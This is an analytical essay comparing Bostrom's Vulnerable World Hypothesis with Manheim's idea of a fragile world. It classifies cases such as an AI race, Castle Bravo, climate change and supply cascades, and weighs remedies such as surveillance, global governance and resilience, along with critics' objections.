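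Only Type 1 vulnerabilities involve people who want to cause harm, so intent doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses in the other types. A government that launches a safe first strike kills deliberately, but it may do so because it fears its rival will strike first. In the "worse global warming" scenario, ordinary people drive cars and heat their homes, as they do now. In the strange-matter disaster, everyone involved expects the experiment to be safe.

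The two hypotheses differ in the source of the harm. In Bostrom's main examples, a world becomes vulnerable when people gain a capability that crosses a threshold, such as the ability to destroy a city with household materials. In a fragile world, people gain many useful technologies and come to depend on the connections between them, so a fault in one place can stop the rest.

We can apply the replacement test from the Uber case to technologies by asking how much the danger would fall if one of them had never existed. Without the easy bomb, the danger in Bostrom's first example would disappear. A fragile society that had never adopted satellite steering for tractors would be only slightly safer, because it would still depend on remote servers, imported microchips and a few transformer factories. The test is less clear when many systems rely on one supplier or program. Removing that supplier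 or program would reduce the danger a lot, but mainly because so much depends on it, rather than because it is dangerous in itself.

Manheim replaces Bostrom's urn with a robot searching unknown ground for rewards. In Bostrom's scenarios, the robot may walk into a deadly trap. Manheim adds that it may dig so much that the ground collapses under it, even if there are no traps.

### A rival or a fifth type

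Manheim calls fragility a "fifth possibility" beside Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. In a fragile world, an accumulation of white and grey balls leads to collapse. Manheim also describes fragile worlds as a possible subclass of vulnerable ones, so he doesn't see the two hypotheses as rivals.

Bostrom's wording allows for this. A "set of capabilities" could be a large set of individually harmless ones. He also uses "technology" to include organisational techniques, so the drip-bag firms' habit of keeping only four days of stock would count. He comes especially close to Manheim's idea in a note on research into species that may have died out because they adapted to a narrow niche and permanently lost traits they needed elsewhere.

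Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also treats the hypothesis as a claim about whole sets of technologies. Fire is less dangerous in a city that has fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, so nobody can judge how destructive a technology is without considering what else exists alongside it.

Much of the fragility Manheim describes may fit Bostrom's existing types. Bostrom distinguishes accidents from coordination failures by asking whether the people in charge would have gone ahead if they had been able to coordinate. The drip-bag firms would have kept their stock if they could have made a binding agreement, so their shortage resembles Type 2b. Manheim likewise compares underinvestment in resilience to pollution. But well-coordinated firms would still have used the program Bash, because its serious flaw went unnoticed for 25 years, so hidden faults like this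 one are closer to Type 0.

However, neither type accounts for the role of the shock. Carbon dioxide warms the planet whether or not anything else goes wrong, but a small reserve does no harm until something interrupts supply. A fifth type is therefore useful, even if Bostrom's definition already covers such cases.

The classification matters because Bostrom writes that the case for mass surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a black ball exists, then reads Manheim and adds 10 percentage points for fragility. If fragile worlds count as vulnerable, the total rises to 20 per cent and the case for surveillance seems to double. But more surveillance would do almost nothing to reduce the risk from fragility. The reader therefore has to estimate each type of risk separately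 before using the estimates to support any particular remedy.

The difference also affects what would count as good news because, as Manheim points out, proof that no black ball exists would not rule out a fragile world. And if fragility would bring collapse under any form of government, Bostrom's hypothesis would still technically be true, but leaving the semi-anarchic condition would not prevent the collapse.

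### Sorting the hard cases

| Case | Closest fit |
|---|---|
| AI race with a shared hazard | Type 2a |
| "Castle Bravissimo" | Between Type 0 and Type 2a |
| Climate change | Type 2b, if it were much worse |
| Global food and power cascade | Fragile world |
| Gradual disempowerment | Similar to Type 2b, but possibly below the threshold for devastation |

Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be a real example of Type 2a, because a few powerful organisations can cause the harm and each has a reason to risk it. The case would be closer to Type 2b if thousands of companies each ran slightly unsafe systems and the risks added up. It would be a case of fragility if the systems were harmless but hospitals, banks and power companies all failed when one system went down.

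**Castle Bravissimo.** In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. For the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. In the "Castle Bravissimo" scenario, Bostrom imagines that scientists had made a similar mistake about the atmosphere and that the first nuclear test had ended all life on Earth.

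Bostrom then supposes that the scientists had known of a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the matter. A 1 per cent chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive equals 23 million deaths on average, a strong reason to wait. The scientists might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, which would have made this apparent accident partly the result of a race. In reality, the project outlasted the rivalry that started it. The first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered, though the war with Japan was still going on.

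Bostrom imagines a climate more sensitive than the real one because he doesn't think actual climate change clearly threatens civilisation. Its direct damage still fits Type 2b, since it comes from many small emissions adding up. Warming can also act as a shock to a fragile system. If drought cut harvests in several countries and their governments then banned exports, the bans would leave more people hungry than the drought alone.

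**A food and power cascade** is the clearest case of a fragile world if something ordinary sets it off. The farms and power stations would all be useful, and the harm would come from their dependence on one another. If a cyberattack started the cascade, the classification would depend on why the attack did so much damage. Tools that let almost anyone black out a continent would be a Type 1 vulnerability. If a routine attack led to famine because nobody had kept spare parts or fuel, fragility would be the main cause.

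Gradual disempowerment resembles Type 2b because many employers and officials would each replace some people with AI for ordinary reasons. The result might fall short of devastation, but Bostrom also mentions a version of his hypothesis with a higher threshold, which covers extinction and the permanent blighting of humanity's prospects. Lasting disempowerment could qualify under that version.

Disempowerment could also lead to a Type 2a vulnerability. In a note, Bostrom imagines rulers willing to kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually cause revolts and wreck the economy, but AI police and robot workers might prevent both. He adds that such rulers would probably have less reason to kill, because the AI police would keep them in power anyway and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a good standard of living.

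### Comparing the remedies

Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Manheim adds a fifth, investment in resilience.

| Remedy | Against a dangerous capability | Against fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting technology | Useful against particular inventions | Could help, but it is hard to know what to limit |
| Narrowing motives | Weak for Type 1, better when a few governments hold the power | Little effect |
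| Preventive policing | Most useful for Type 1 | Little effect, except on attacks that start a cascade |
| Global governance | Most useful for Types 2a and 2b | Could enforce common standards |
| Investing in resilience | Useful where a defence exists | The most direct remedy |

**Limiting technology.** Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention because it is unrealistic and would do so much harm that it would be a catastrophe in itself. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build.

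Manheim thinks restrictions could reduce fragility too, but a regulator would struggle to choose a target. Farm software, cloud storage and cheap valves are all useful, and banning any one of them would do little to reduce fragility. Restricting how people use a technology would make more sense, such as by requiring a hospital to keep a working alternative before it moves its records to a remote server. A complete halt to technological development would also leave today's weaknesses in place.

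Halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose the number of such people needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers moves only about three-tenths of a step along that six-step range, so it would change the outcome in about 5 per cent of cases. Bostrom's own estimate is a 5 or 10 per cent reduction in risk. Changing motives is more promising for Type 2a, where a more peaceful attitude in two or three governments could prevent a war.

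Fragility can build up without attackers, so removing them wouldn't stop it. More altruistic managers might keep larger reserves, but a firm that did so alone would lose customers to its rivals. Bostrom describes a similar difficulty with Type 2b. He suspects that at least half of people would take a harmful action that saved them 1 per cent of their income. If greater altruism raised the saving needed to tempt them to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only when the action saved between 1 and 2 per cent. More altruistic managers also couldn't correct a fault that nobody knew about.

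**Preventive policing.** Police can intercept someone who is building a bomb, but a company that declines to buy a backup system is doing nothing illegal. Even if a law required backups, inspectors could enforce it with a few visits a year instead of constant surveillance. Constant surveillance is also unnecessary in the "worse global warming" scenario, because governments could fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped. To reduce fragility, governments need information about systems, such as which suppliers share a factory, rather than about people's private behaviour.

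**Global governance.** A world authority could forbid a first strike, inspect weapons sites and make every country cut its emissions. It could reduce fragility by requiring minimum reserves everywhere, so that no country could attract business by allowing thinner ones, and by discouraging export bans during a shortage. Countries can also cooperate successfully on a single problem without a world government. Bostrom notes the success of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

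A world authority would be no better than anyone else at seeing hidden faults. It could also create new ones by imposing a single technical standard, since every country would then share that standard's flaws.

**Investing in resilience.** Fuel stores, spare transformers and rehearsed manual methods help in a breakdown whatever its cause, including causes nobody foresaw. Manheim wants researchers to prioritise technologies that promote resilience and to consider how other inventions might fail. Bostrom also supports protective work such as disease monitoring and better air filters. But food stores would not protect a city from an easily made bomb, and some weapons may have no adequate defence.

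### Eight thousand attackers

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, about 80 would still succeed. Ordinary policing would not be enough, which is why Bostrom considers a measure as extreme as his "High-tech Panopticon".

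Everyone in this imagined system wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could misuse it.

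Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear threat before building a surveillance system would be risky. A blogger might publish a simple recipe for mass destruction, leaving only hours or days to respond, while a reliable system would take years to build. Governments could therefore build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system ready to be used for oppression as soon as someone chose to. Safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. He also suggests that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from being started in a crisis.

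### When the remedy is a single point of failure

Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, no other country would be left to try an alternative or show that it worked better.

China's Great Leap Forward is an example on a national scale. From 1958 the government promoted farming methods that included planting seeds too close together and ploughing too deeply. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from villages based on those reports. Tens of millions of people died in the resulting famine. Because one authority set the methods, farms across the country made the same mistakes, where farms deciding separately would have made different ones. China could eventually import grain from countries with other policies, which would be impossible if a world authority made the same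 mistake everywhere.

Surveillance has a technical version of this weakness. Bostrom argues that policing and global governance together would make it safe to keep developing technology in most vulnerable worlds. If people believed that, they might let dangerous tools spread, expecting that the police could always intervene. A faulty software update like CrowdStrike's could then disable every monitoring station at once, while people still had the tools. Under Manheim's hypothesis, the surveillance system could therefore become one of the most dangerous parts of a fragile world. Separate national systems running different software would reduce this risk but make coordination harder.

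### What Bostrom recommends

People disagree about whether Bostrom supports mass surveillance or only analyses it. In the comments under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his argument, one commenter objects that the essay treats positions Bostrom merely analyses as if he advocated them. The essay's author replies by citing the policy summary at the start of Bostrom's paper, which states that a general ability to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

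Bostrom argues that preventing some dangers would require surveillance, and he counts this as a reason in its favour, but he says he has not judged whether it would be desirable overall. Futurism quotes him telling a TED audience that mass surveillance and global governance have "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". In his paper, he writes that he will say almost nothing about those downsides because they are already well known. He therefore explains what surveillance might achieve without showing that anyone should build it.

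The essay's author also argues that cheap vaccines or protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease without surveillance. The commenter replies that a Type 1 vulnerability must devastate civilisation by default, so a disease that vaccines could stop would not qualify. The commenter is right about the definition, but a government deciding whether to build the panopticon would not know in advance whether a defence would work. It might give up liberties to prevent a disaster that vaccines could have prevented.

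The author's stronger objection is that a government with the power to prevent a catastrophe may use that power for something else. For example, economists have long considered farm subsidies wasteful, yet most governments keep them because they please a small and politically active group. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the danger that remedies for catastrophe will do more harm than good. They worry that a small, unrepresentative group has too much influence over which risks count and what to do about them, and call for more democratic ways to decide.

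### Who would do the watching

The political scientists Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry object to how Bostrom thinks about security. Their paper *Existential security* (2023) calls his hypothesis the most dramatic example so far of where an uncritical approach to security can lead. Governments have long used threats to national survival to justify exceptional powers. These threats usually have an identifiable source, such as an approaching army, and the powers can lapse when it is gone. But a government that aims to remove every condition that might one day allow a catastrophe has no obvious point at which to stop.

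They also doubt that anyone could act for "humanity", because states are unequal and the most powerful would probably decide what counted as a danger. They think a "global security elite" might then pursue its own interests in everyone's name. Bostrom gives this worry some support by accepting that one dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary control. The objection would also apply to emergency powers for protecting fragile systems, although a rule about spare transformers gives officials much less power than making everyone wear a camera.

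Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who also writes about global risks, thinks that Hobson and Corry partly misunderstand Bostrom, because the measures Bostrom discusses are proportional to the danger. In an unlucky world, something like the panopticon might be necessary for survival. But he raises a different problem in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. Oppressive surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death.

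A novel is weak evidence for this effect, though Ćirković also cites scholars who have written about the destructive side of totalitarian movements. The effect's importance depends on how well the surveillance works. If the system stopped 99 per cent of attackers, it would have to increase their number more than 100-fold before more attacks succeeded than without it. If it stopped only half, doubling their number would cancel the benefit. An oppressive system that works badly could therefore be the worst outcome.

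### Less drastic alternatives

Ćirković suggests that researchers map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that governments could identify dangerous lines of development before anyone reached them. Experts would combine several forecasting methods, such as surveys of specialists and analysis of patents. He compares these experts to a mechanic, who can tell which parts of a car are likely to fail without monitoring every one.

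The comparison is too optimistic for black balls, because a mechanic has seen many broken cars and nobody has seen a black ball. A good map could also show attackers where to look. The comparison fits fragile systems better, since the connections between suppliers, power stations and computers already exist and some have failed before. For these systems, researchers would need a map of what a technology needs to keep running, rather than what people needed to know to invent it.

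Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while protecting liberty at least as well as today's laws do. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems operate with little outside oversight or competition, because this leaves obvious ways to improve them. He does not offer a design, and he says people should be extremely hesitant to accept the kind of regime Bostrom describes. Any such system would also have to keep its protections after a change of government removed the people who had promised to respect them.
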